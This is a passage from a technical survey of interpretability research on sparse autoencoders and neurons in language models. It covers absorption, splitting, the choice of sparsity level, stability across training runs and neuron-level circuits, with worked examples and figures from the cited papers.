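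*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text. Two descriptions of a frame might differ in colour, texture and attractiveness but agree on the shape and the object. The sparse shift autoencoder represents the difference between their activation vectors using as few changed concepts as possible. Concepts that stay the same cancel out, so the model may have more concepts than dimensions, as long as the number of concepts that change in at least one pair does not exceed the number of dimensions. The proof reuses the counting argument of Lachapelle and colleagues, with pairs in place of tasks. For any two concepts, each must change in some pair of descriptions where the other does not.

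The guarantee assumes unlimited data, linear concepts and the right level of sparsity. Mueller and colleagues found considerable side effects when they steered with these autoencoders, so at least one of these assumptions probably did not hold.

Labels are the most direct way to choose between codes that fit the data equally well, but they help only with the concepts they cover. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) points out that labelling the style of an input doesn't guarantee that a model will separate style from content. Similarly, labels for tense are consistent with the code (z₁, z₁ + z₂), although raising its first unit alone also changes sentiment.

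### Correlated concepts

If every past-tense sentence in the data is negative and every present-tense sentence is positive, those data can't be used to separate tense from sentiment. If the correlation is imperfect, the sentences that break this pattern provide some evidence. When both concepts take the values +1 and −1 equally often and have a correlation of ρ, they have opposite values in a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the sentences. Out of 10,000 sentences, that is 500 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99.

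A method may still gain little from using these cases. At a correlation of 0.9, one unit for z₁ + z₂ captures 95% of the two concepts' combined variance, so a dictionary with few latents to spare loses little by merging them. However, correlation had no consistent effect on steering in the experiments of Mueller and colleagues.

In the rotation argument, entangled and disentangled codes fit the data equally well, but when concepts are correlated, a method that assumes they are independent fits the data better by mixing them. A generative model with separate, independent units for height and foot length would produce many tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data. It fits better if one unit stands for overall size and another for deviations from the usual proportions. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove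 that when the true concepts are dependent, a model with independent units can match the data distribution only if its code is entangled.

The researchers trained 4,260 models to see whether this happened in practice. In one set of images, object size correlated strongly with viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on it, even the one with the best disentanglement score mixed the two concepts in two units. One unit followed the main trend in the data and the other followed departures from it, much as in the sum-and-difference layout. The researchers could undo the mixing with a few labels after training, or reduce it by training on pairs. The mixing matters if the code will later be applied to different data. For instance, a model of height and foot length trained on one age group may be applied to people with other proportions.

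### Common concepts first

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider what happens when a dictionary has fewer latents than the network has concepts. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a much longer fixed list. They then prove that a dictionary with m latents that reconstructs the activations nearly as well as possible, with at most K latents active, recovers every atom i for which

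pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, T(m) is the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the list of atoms guaranteed to be recovered extends to rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the guaranteed list grows only with the square root of m, so using 256 times as many latents makes it 16 times as long. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than guaranteed.

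The theorem requires that each atom sometimes appears without each of the others. A dictionary could save a latent by merging "tree" and "sidewalk", but it would need a second latent to cancel the sidewalk whenever a tree appeared without one. Merging therefore helps only if the two rarely appear separately. Another theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific concept such as "dog" never appears without a general one such as "pet".

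The theory makes three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should have counterparts in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents for the concepts that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary should have latents for a general concept as well as for its special cases.

They contradict the common view that latents keep splitting into narrower ones as a dictionary grows, and that the list of concepts therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of dictionary size.

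Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn whole texts into vectors. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in each of the five larger sizes, and common latents were more likely to persist. Across dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. At most 15% of principal components, which follow the directions of greatest variance, matched, and usually close to none did.

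The test of the third prediction used word prefixes, places and biological species. Average recovery was best at the two largest sizes for every level of each hierarchy. A general latent can disappear and return, as it did for the letter "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words that activated the latent chosen for "starts with a".

| Latents in the dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
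|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included part of the direction for "a", so the general latent often did not activate. But the researchers had also allowed more latents to be active in larger dictionaries, from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. The splitting therefore seems to have come mainly from the researchers' limit on active latents.

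These results are good evidence that dictionaries of different sizes find shared structure, but weaker evidence that the shared directions are single concepts. A match required a cosine similarity of 0.7, and an even mixture of two directions at right angles would match either one, since its similarity with each is 0.71. Dictionaries could also match because they share a bias. The tests used text embeddings, whereas Karvonen and colleagues studied activations inside language models and found that most dictionary designs got worse at removing a concept as the dictionaries grew. Peng and colleagues would expect this if the larger dictionaries had too few active latents, but they leave tests on language model activations to future work.

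The second test also shows how much a dictionary's directions depend on the text used to train it. At least 41% of the directions in each comparison had no match, although the network was the same. Some of that mismatch would remain even with identical text, because training runs differ.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A dictionary trained on a network's activations may recover structure that was already in the text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with random weights and between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions randomized every weight, while another kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector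 each time it appeared.

The evaluation covered 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of what activated it, then used that explanation to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In the larger models, random and trained networks scored similarly, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

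In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts. In the random models, most latents responded to only one token or a few, even in later layers. A latent for a single word is easy to explain, but the tokenizer has already separated that word from all others before the network runs.

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about where the sparse structure comes from. The first is that the input already contains many sparse concepts in superposition and a random network preserves them. If x = Dz plus noise, where z is sparse, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives (WD)z plus noise, which is the same sparse code with new directions. The second is that the network strengthens or creates this structure. In a toy experiment, they passed sparse mixtures and Gaussian noise through a small random network. The outputs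 from the two inputs were almost equally easy to compress into a few active latents, which supports the second hypothesis. They found some evidence for each hypothesis and left open which matters more in transformers.

The control suggests that the two hypotheses explain different things. A random network may create some of the structure by making activations sparser whatever its input, but a latent can have a meaning in terms of the text only if the activations carry information about the text. The control's near-chance scores are consistent with this.

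### What remains for the method

A method can fail to separate concepts even when the data contain enough evidence to separate them. *Complete or Sparse* varied both the data and the units in small classifiers with as many units as concepts. The concepts were either sparse and non-negative or spread over a sphere, and the units either could take any value or passed through a ReLU. All four combinations recovered the concepts up to a linear mixture, but only sparse concepts with ReLU units led to one concept per unit.

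The paper's theorem for this case also assumes that the units have a fixed variance and that training favours small activations. To see why these assumptions help, suppose two independent, non-negative concepts z₁ and z₂ have the same mean and variance, and a unit's activation is az₁ + bz₂, with a and b non-negative. Fixing the unit's variance fixes a² + b², say at 1. Its mean activation is then proportional to a + b, which is 1 if the unit depends on only one concept and about 1.41 if it weights both equally. Keeping activations small therefore favours units that depend on only one concept.

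Even when the data are fixed, the choice of method also affects how many concepts researchers find in a network. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares two ways of learning a dictionary for the image model CLIP, with the same number of latents and about 128 of them active. A ReLU autoencoder found about 4,000 directions that recurred between training runs, and the paper's own algorithm found about 9,000. Some of the extra directions looked like finer versions of a single ReLU latent. Neither figure is a count of the concepts in CLIP. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that even an autoencoder built to give nearly the same answer every time may not have recovered the process that generated the data.

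## How the extraction algorithm shapes the result

A sparse autoencoder may learn latents that mix concepts, because mixing can lower its training loss. This can happen even when the network gives every concept its own direction and the data contain ample evidence to tell these directions apart.

### Absorption

Every dog is an animal, so the concept "animal" is present whenever "dog" is. Suppose a network stores "animal" along a direction a and "dog" along a direction d, where a and d have length 1 and are at right angles. A text about a dog then produces the activation vector a + d, and a text about any other animal produces a.

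Two different dictionaries, each with two latents, reconstruct both vectors perfectly:

| Dictionary | First latent | Second latent | Active latents on a dog | L1 penalty on a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Direction a, fires on every animal | Direction d, fires on dogs | 2 | 2λ |
| Merged | Direction a, fires on every animal except dogs | Direction (a + d)/√2, fires on dogs | 1 | 1.41λ |

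The merged dictionary uses one fewer active latent on every dog and does no worse on other inputs. Its L1 penalty is also lower, because one latent with the value √2 replaces two with the value 1. The encoder can easily keep the first latent off for dogs, since a·x − d·x is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. A loss that measures only reconstruction and sparsity therefore favours the merged dictionary, although its latents match the concepts less well.

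Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because the latent for the specific concept absorbs the direction of the general one. They trained small autoencoders on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, each got its own latent. They then made the second concept, active on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside the first, which was active on 25%. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing its concept, and the second latent's direction became a sum of both concepts' directions. This lowers the average number of active latents per input from 0.40 to 0.35.

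The same pattern appears in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", which has a latent of its own. The "short" latent is only slightly aligned with the direction that a linear probe uses for "starts with S", but it fires strongly enough to compensate. Setting it to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S direction from the "short" latent. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

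Absorption raises the number of predictors only for the general concept. An exact readout for "animal" needs the animal latent plus one latent for each kind of animal that has absorbed it, while "dog" still needs just one. If each kind is rare, the extra latents barely improve accuracy, but someone who relies on the animal latent alone cannot tell which animals it misses. This matters most for concepts such as deceptive behaviour, where an auditor needs a latent that catches every case.

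### Splitting and learned combinations

A larger dictionary may have enough latents to absorb "animal" into the latents for every kind of animal. The general latent then never fires, and training can reuse it for something else. In this case, called splitting, several narrower latents in a large dictionary replace one latent in a small one. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", so a readout for "starts with L" needs both, just as the example of the ten dog breeds needs one predictor for each breed. They detected the split because a sparse probe's score jumped when the probe used two latents instead of one. Splitting is less misleading than absorption, because no latent appears to cover the whole concept while missing some of it.

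Merging concepts can also reduce the number of active latents when neither concept implies the other, as in the dictionary with one latent for each combination of tense and sentiment. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. If the dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs just one active latent to represent the blue square, but detecting "blue" then takes three predictors, one for each shape. Unlike absorption, this arrangement uses extra latents, so larger dictionaries have more room for it.

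In a dictionary of limited size, a latent used for such a combination can't be used for a rare concept. Suppose a ReLU autoencoder is trained with λ = 0.2, and every concept has strength 1 and a direction orthogonal to the others. Adding a latent for a concept without one lowers the loss by (1 − λ/2)² = 0.81 each time the concept occurs. Adding a latent for a combination of two concepts that already have latents lowers it by (2 − √2)λ − λ²/4 = 0.11 each time both occur. The combination's latent therefore lowers the average loss more if the combination is at least about eight times as common as the missing concept.

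To find out whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein decomposed into second-level latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Absorption would produce this result if texts about Einstein usually activate those concepts too. However, the second autoencoder is trained to reconstruct whatever directions it is given from shared parts, so the decomposition alone doesn't show that the network represents Einstein as the sum of these parts.

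Leask and colleagues also inserted latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Latents unlike anything in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, which means it had missed some information. Latents similar to existing ones usually made the reconstructions worse, because the same information was counted twice. Some latents resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as a combination of them would. The researchers conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose, and they suggest trying several for each task. This conclusion is less encouraging than the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, under which common concepts keep their latents as dictionaries grow.

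### Choosing the number of active latents

Since sparsity drives absorption, a natural remedy is to let more latents be active, but *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that L0, the number of active latents per input, can be too high as well as too low. Most of the paper's dictionaries use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs and so fixes only the average L0.

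Their first toy model has five concepts, two of them active on average. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five correctly. With L0 set to 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even though training started there. When one concept was correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each took on some of its direction, in a positive amount if the correlation was positive and a negative amount if it was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter direction.

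A latent that mixes two concepts can give better reconstructions than one that represents a single concept. In a simplified case, suppose that concept 1 is always present, concept 0 is present 60% of the time, and only one latent may fire, always at the same strength. If the latent represents concept 1 alone, the average squared error is 0.6. If its direction also includes 0.6 of concept 0, the error falls to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

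A larger toy model had 50 concepts, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts, and the latents for common concepts were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. Many researchers compare designs by reconstruction accuracy at a given L0, and here that comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

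To choose L0 without knowing the true concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso project each activation vector onto each latent's direction. Most concepts are absent from any given input, so most of these projections should be near zero if the latents are pure. Latents that mix concepts have larger projections on unrelated inputs. They sort all the projections in a batch and take one roughly halfway down the list, well below those of the latents that should be active. They then train dictionaries at a range of L0 values and look for the L0 at which this projection is lowest, or beyond which it stops falling steeply.

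In the larger toy model, the number was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the number stopped falling steeply at an L0 of around 200, where sparse probes also did best. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

The figure of 200 is less certain than this agreement suggests. For Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed, so the best value may differ between latents. The toy models also use directions at right angles to each other, which is impossible for 32,768 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so even pure latents would have some projection on unrelated inputs. When Chanin and colleagues looked for first-letter latents in other dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, they found the cleanest ones at an L0 of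 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second. Latents in sparser dictionaries missed many words, and those in denser dictionaries fired on too many. The right L0 may therefore depend on the concept as well as the network.

### Shapes that an encoder can and cannot match

The encoder's design also limits which concepts a single latent can match. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares designs by the region of activation space in which a latent fires.

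A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts form clusters along a line from the origin, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. Any latent that fires on the middle cluster also fires on at least one of the outer clusters, so no single latent can match the middle one. A readout can still isolate it by taking a latent that fires beyond 1.5 and subtracting a multiple of one that fires beyond 2.5. The concept then needs two predictors because of the encoder, even though its cluster is compact. In a two-dimensional test, the best ReLU latents had a perfect F1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 for one that it couldn't.

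In a Top-K autoencoder, latents compete to activate, which allows more flexible activation regions. But these regions mainly separate concepts by direction, and every input activates the same number of latents, k. This suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. Top-K dictionaries explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than its number of dimensions. A small k therefore loses much of the highest-dimensional concepts, and a large k uses more latents than the lowest-dimensional ones need.

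The researchers designed SpaDE to avoid both problems, and Mueller and colleagues also tested it. A latent fires only if its learned point is among the closest to the input. The number of latents that fire can vary, but their values always add up to 1. In the two-dimensional test, SpaDE had latents that matched both clusters perfectly, and in an image model, some of its latents matched whole classes of photographs, such as French horns.

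SpaDE handles concepts that stretch over a long distance less well. If sentiment runs along a line from mild to extreme, the two ends are far apart, and SpaDE will tend to cover them with different latents. A readout then needs several predictors for a concept that one ReLU latent could represent. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialized when it is very sparse. They also tested only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence has a tense and a sentiment at the same time.

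### Training the same dictionary twice

The random starting weights affect the result even when the network, the data and the design are fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of Top-K autoencoders on identical data in the same order. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. For one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so any one dictionary is likely to lack some interpretable latents that another run would find.

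Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K dictionaries on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in other runs. The average was about 75%, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the network and dictionary size differed, and a match required only similar decoder directions. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares several designs with 16,384 latents.

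| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-K | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-K | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but in the main Top-K setting that share levelled off at about 8%. Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. After brief further training, dictionaries built from the latents most likely to reappear reconstructed activations almost as well as the original dictionaries.

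Stable latents can still be entangled. In the example of animals and dogs, the merged dictionary has the lower loss whatever the starting weights, so every successful run should absorb "animal" into "dog". ReLU dictionaries were the most stable in this comparison, but they had the largest side effects when Mueller and colleagues steered with them. Stability is more useful for ruling out structure that comes from the method alone. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, even though their automatic descriptions could still score well.

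Raising L0 to avoid mixing may make a dictionary less reproducible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. If that holds more widely, the value of around 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour could be close to the point where reproducibility collapses. But the two results come from different experiments, and 256 may have been too many for the network in the stability experiment. The same paper shows that six statistics from a single run can predict which latents are stable with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone. Most of the improvement came from measuring how closely other latents crowd around a given one.

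### The latents of a yellow shovel

Within a single dictionary, the latents that carry a concept can also change from one input to the next. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun with those active on the same noun after they added an adjective. Between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents typically switched off, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. More switched off as the researchers added further adjectives, up to five. A readout fitted on plain nouns could therefore depend on latents that are inactive on longer phrases.

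Top-K dictionaries can't pass this test, because a new latent can become active only if another stops. The loss also occurred in other designs, including nested Matryoshka dictionaries, which should be less prone to absorption. Bolik and colleagues conclude that absorption explains at most part of the loss. Among lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% had an input close to zero at the noun when they switched off, so the adjective had usually not pushed them far below their thresholds.

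The experiment can't separate the dictionary's contribution from the network's, because adding "yellow" also changes the activation vector at "shovel". If the network represents the two shovels differently, an accurate dictionary should show a difference too. A linear probe for "shovel", trained on plain nouns and tested on the longer phrases, would show whether the information is still present when the latents are no longer active.

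### Whether two dictionaries can both be right

Two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts lie on curved shapes, such as the circle of weekdays. When a dictionary covers a circle with latents for different sections, the sections can begin anywhere, so two training runs may learn "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same shape. Someone comparing individual latents would find few matches, even though both dictionaries preserve the circle.

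Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show how this increases the number of predictors. For each shape, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. For calendar years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit. The dictionaries covered each shape with many overlapping latents, rather than using a few for the whole shape or dividing it neatly into sections.

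Gerasimov and colleagues found partial support for this defence. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but the main directions they spanned in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in others. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 concepts had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 reliably, but each latent for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

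In GPT-2, though, the shared region was much larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively spanned about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space, and the stable ones spanned 80%. Two sets of directions that each fill more than half of a space will overlap considerably, so their overlap is weak evidence that the unstable latents describe a few compact shapes. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable latent.

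The defence also covers only some uses of a dictionary. A readout can recover the day from any set of latents that spans the weekday plane, so the choice among them matters little for prediction. The separate and merged dictionaries for animals reconstruct the same vectors equally well, but only the separate one has a latent that detects every animal. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the network truly uses. On that view, a dictionary is better or worse only for a particular purpose.

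### A guarantee from differences between inputs

Another response is to change the training problem so that only the true concepts solve it. Joshi and colleagues attempt this with sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between paired inputs. The encoder and decoder are both linear, apart from added constants. Training minimizes reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero units below a limit β.

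Without the limit, the units recover the changes only up to an invertible linear mixture. With it, they recover them up to order and scale. Besides linear concepts and pairs that change either of any two concepts without the other, the guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The concepts that change have linearly independent directions, and their changes vary enough to span every combination of them.
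- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so that exact cancellations have probability zero.
- The autoencoder has one unit per changing concept, and β equals the true average number of changes.

Suppose tense and sentiment are graded concepts, and both change in a fraction p of the pairs while exactly one changes in the rest. The true code has 1 + p nonzero units on average. The sum-and-difference code has 2, because a change in either concept alters both units, so a limit of 1 + p rules it out.

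The example also shows why continuous changes matter. If both concepts can only be +1 or −1, reversing both leaves either the sum or the difference unchanged. The sum-and-difference code then has 2 − p nonzero units on average, which is fewer than the true code has when p is above one half, so the limit no longer excludes the entangled code. Many concepts in language, including grammatical tense, are closer to having a few fixed values than a continuous range.

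Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored the results by MCC. The table compares the method with the best of four ordinary sparse autoencoders and with supervised linear probes.

| Pairs of texts | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts, which may change together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
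| Two correlated concepts, one changing at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Refusal of requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The first row is weak evidence about disentanglement because it has no second changing concept to mix in. The advantage was largest for correlated concepts that changed one at a time, which is the most informative kind of pair. On the three existing datasets in the last rows, the advantage over ordinary autoencoders was small, and the score for biographies varied widely between runs.

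The experiments on language models also depart from the theorem. They penalize the sizes of the changes rather than their number, and they use as many units as the activation vector has dimensions, because nobody knows how many concepts change in real text. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of units beyond the number of changing concepts, MCC fell substantially while steering became more accurate.

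## Whether a network's own neurons are already disentangled

If a network's neurons already matched concepts well enough, nobody would need to train a dictionary. For years, most interpretability researchers assumed that they didn't. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, supported this view by finding that 100 random SAE latents were significantly more interpretable on average than 100 random neurons. In 2026, several groups challenged the assumption with evidence about the neurons in MLP layers rather than the coordinates of the residual stream.

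### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many units a circuit needs when it is built from neurons and when it is built from SAE latents. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should score "are" above "is" after "The parents", and "is" above "are" after "The parent". The model's margin is its score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

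The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on the margin, kept the top k and set all the others to their average values. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full is the normal margin, m_circuit is the margin with only the circuit intact, and m_none is the margin with every unit averaged. If these are 4, 3.8 and 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also averaged only the circuit, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

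The result depended on which numbers counted as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, in which every coordinate is a weighted sum of all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. The output adds no information, but it mixes the neurons together, so describing the same behaviour takes far more coordinates.

The ranking method mattered too. A unit's effect is roughly the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the slope of the margin with respect to that activation. This slope varies in a nonlinear network, so the usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages it at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which calculates one slope after replacing each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. They used this approximation only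 for ranking and tested the circuits on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and neuron circuits were as sparse as SAE circuits.

Two hundred is small for a whole network but large for one concept. The paired sentences differ only in grammatical number, so a neuron whose activation doesn't change gets an estimated effect of zero. All the selected neurons therefore respond to number in some way, although a probe might read it from one or two of them. (The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts twice.)

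Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. A single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tested. This is good evidence that some neurons have a clear role, but it leaves 234 of the 257 neurons unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits are too large for a person to interpret easily.

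### A second look at the early evidence

Cammarata argues more broadly that researchers misread the examples that first convinced them neurons were hopelessly mixed. Many of these came from the image model InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for different kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network short of neurons should instead store unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

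In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

Cammarata's main explanation for the remaining polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains why the three share a neuron, but a readout for the letters "iy" based on this neuron would still give false alarms on "do it yourself".

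### How the estimate reaches 90%

Cammarata's headline figure counts each neuron twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones. The reason lies in the gated MLPs of most current language models. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g (the gate) and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. Strong activations therefore usually need a positive g, and their sign is the sign of u. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use the approximation for this case, which we can rewrite as

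a ≈ g · u = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²] / 4

If a neuron's two weight vectors are equally long, then for inputs of a fixed length, the neuron's activation is most positive when the input points along their sum and most negative when it points along the gate vector minus the other vector. These two directions are at right angles, so positive and negative activations can come from unrelated inputs. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole.

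In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The share of whole neurons with one job could be much lower. If 10% of poles don't have one main job, they belong to between 10% and 20% of neurons, and even when both of a neuron's poles have one main job, those jobs can be unrelated. Splitting each activation into its positive and negative parts separates the two jobs but doubles the number of units.

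The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparent exceptions were errors in the tools. Several "unrelated" responses of the Titanic neuron came just before the word "boat", but the tool had analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata treats 90% as a rough guide.

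### Strong activations are cleaner than weak ones

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons together. Keeping the strongest 320 on each token and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2 would rise to 2.058, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 6%.

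The researchers then grouped each neuron's important activations into modes, based on which parts of the network caused each activation and which parts used it. They chose this basis because texts on different topics can lead to the same computation. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

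AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron studied, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted its behaviour:

- A judge model with the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

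The first result is less impressive for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its flags would be right.

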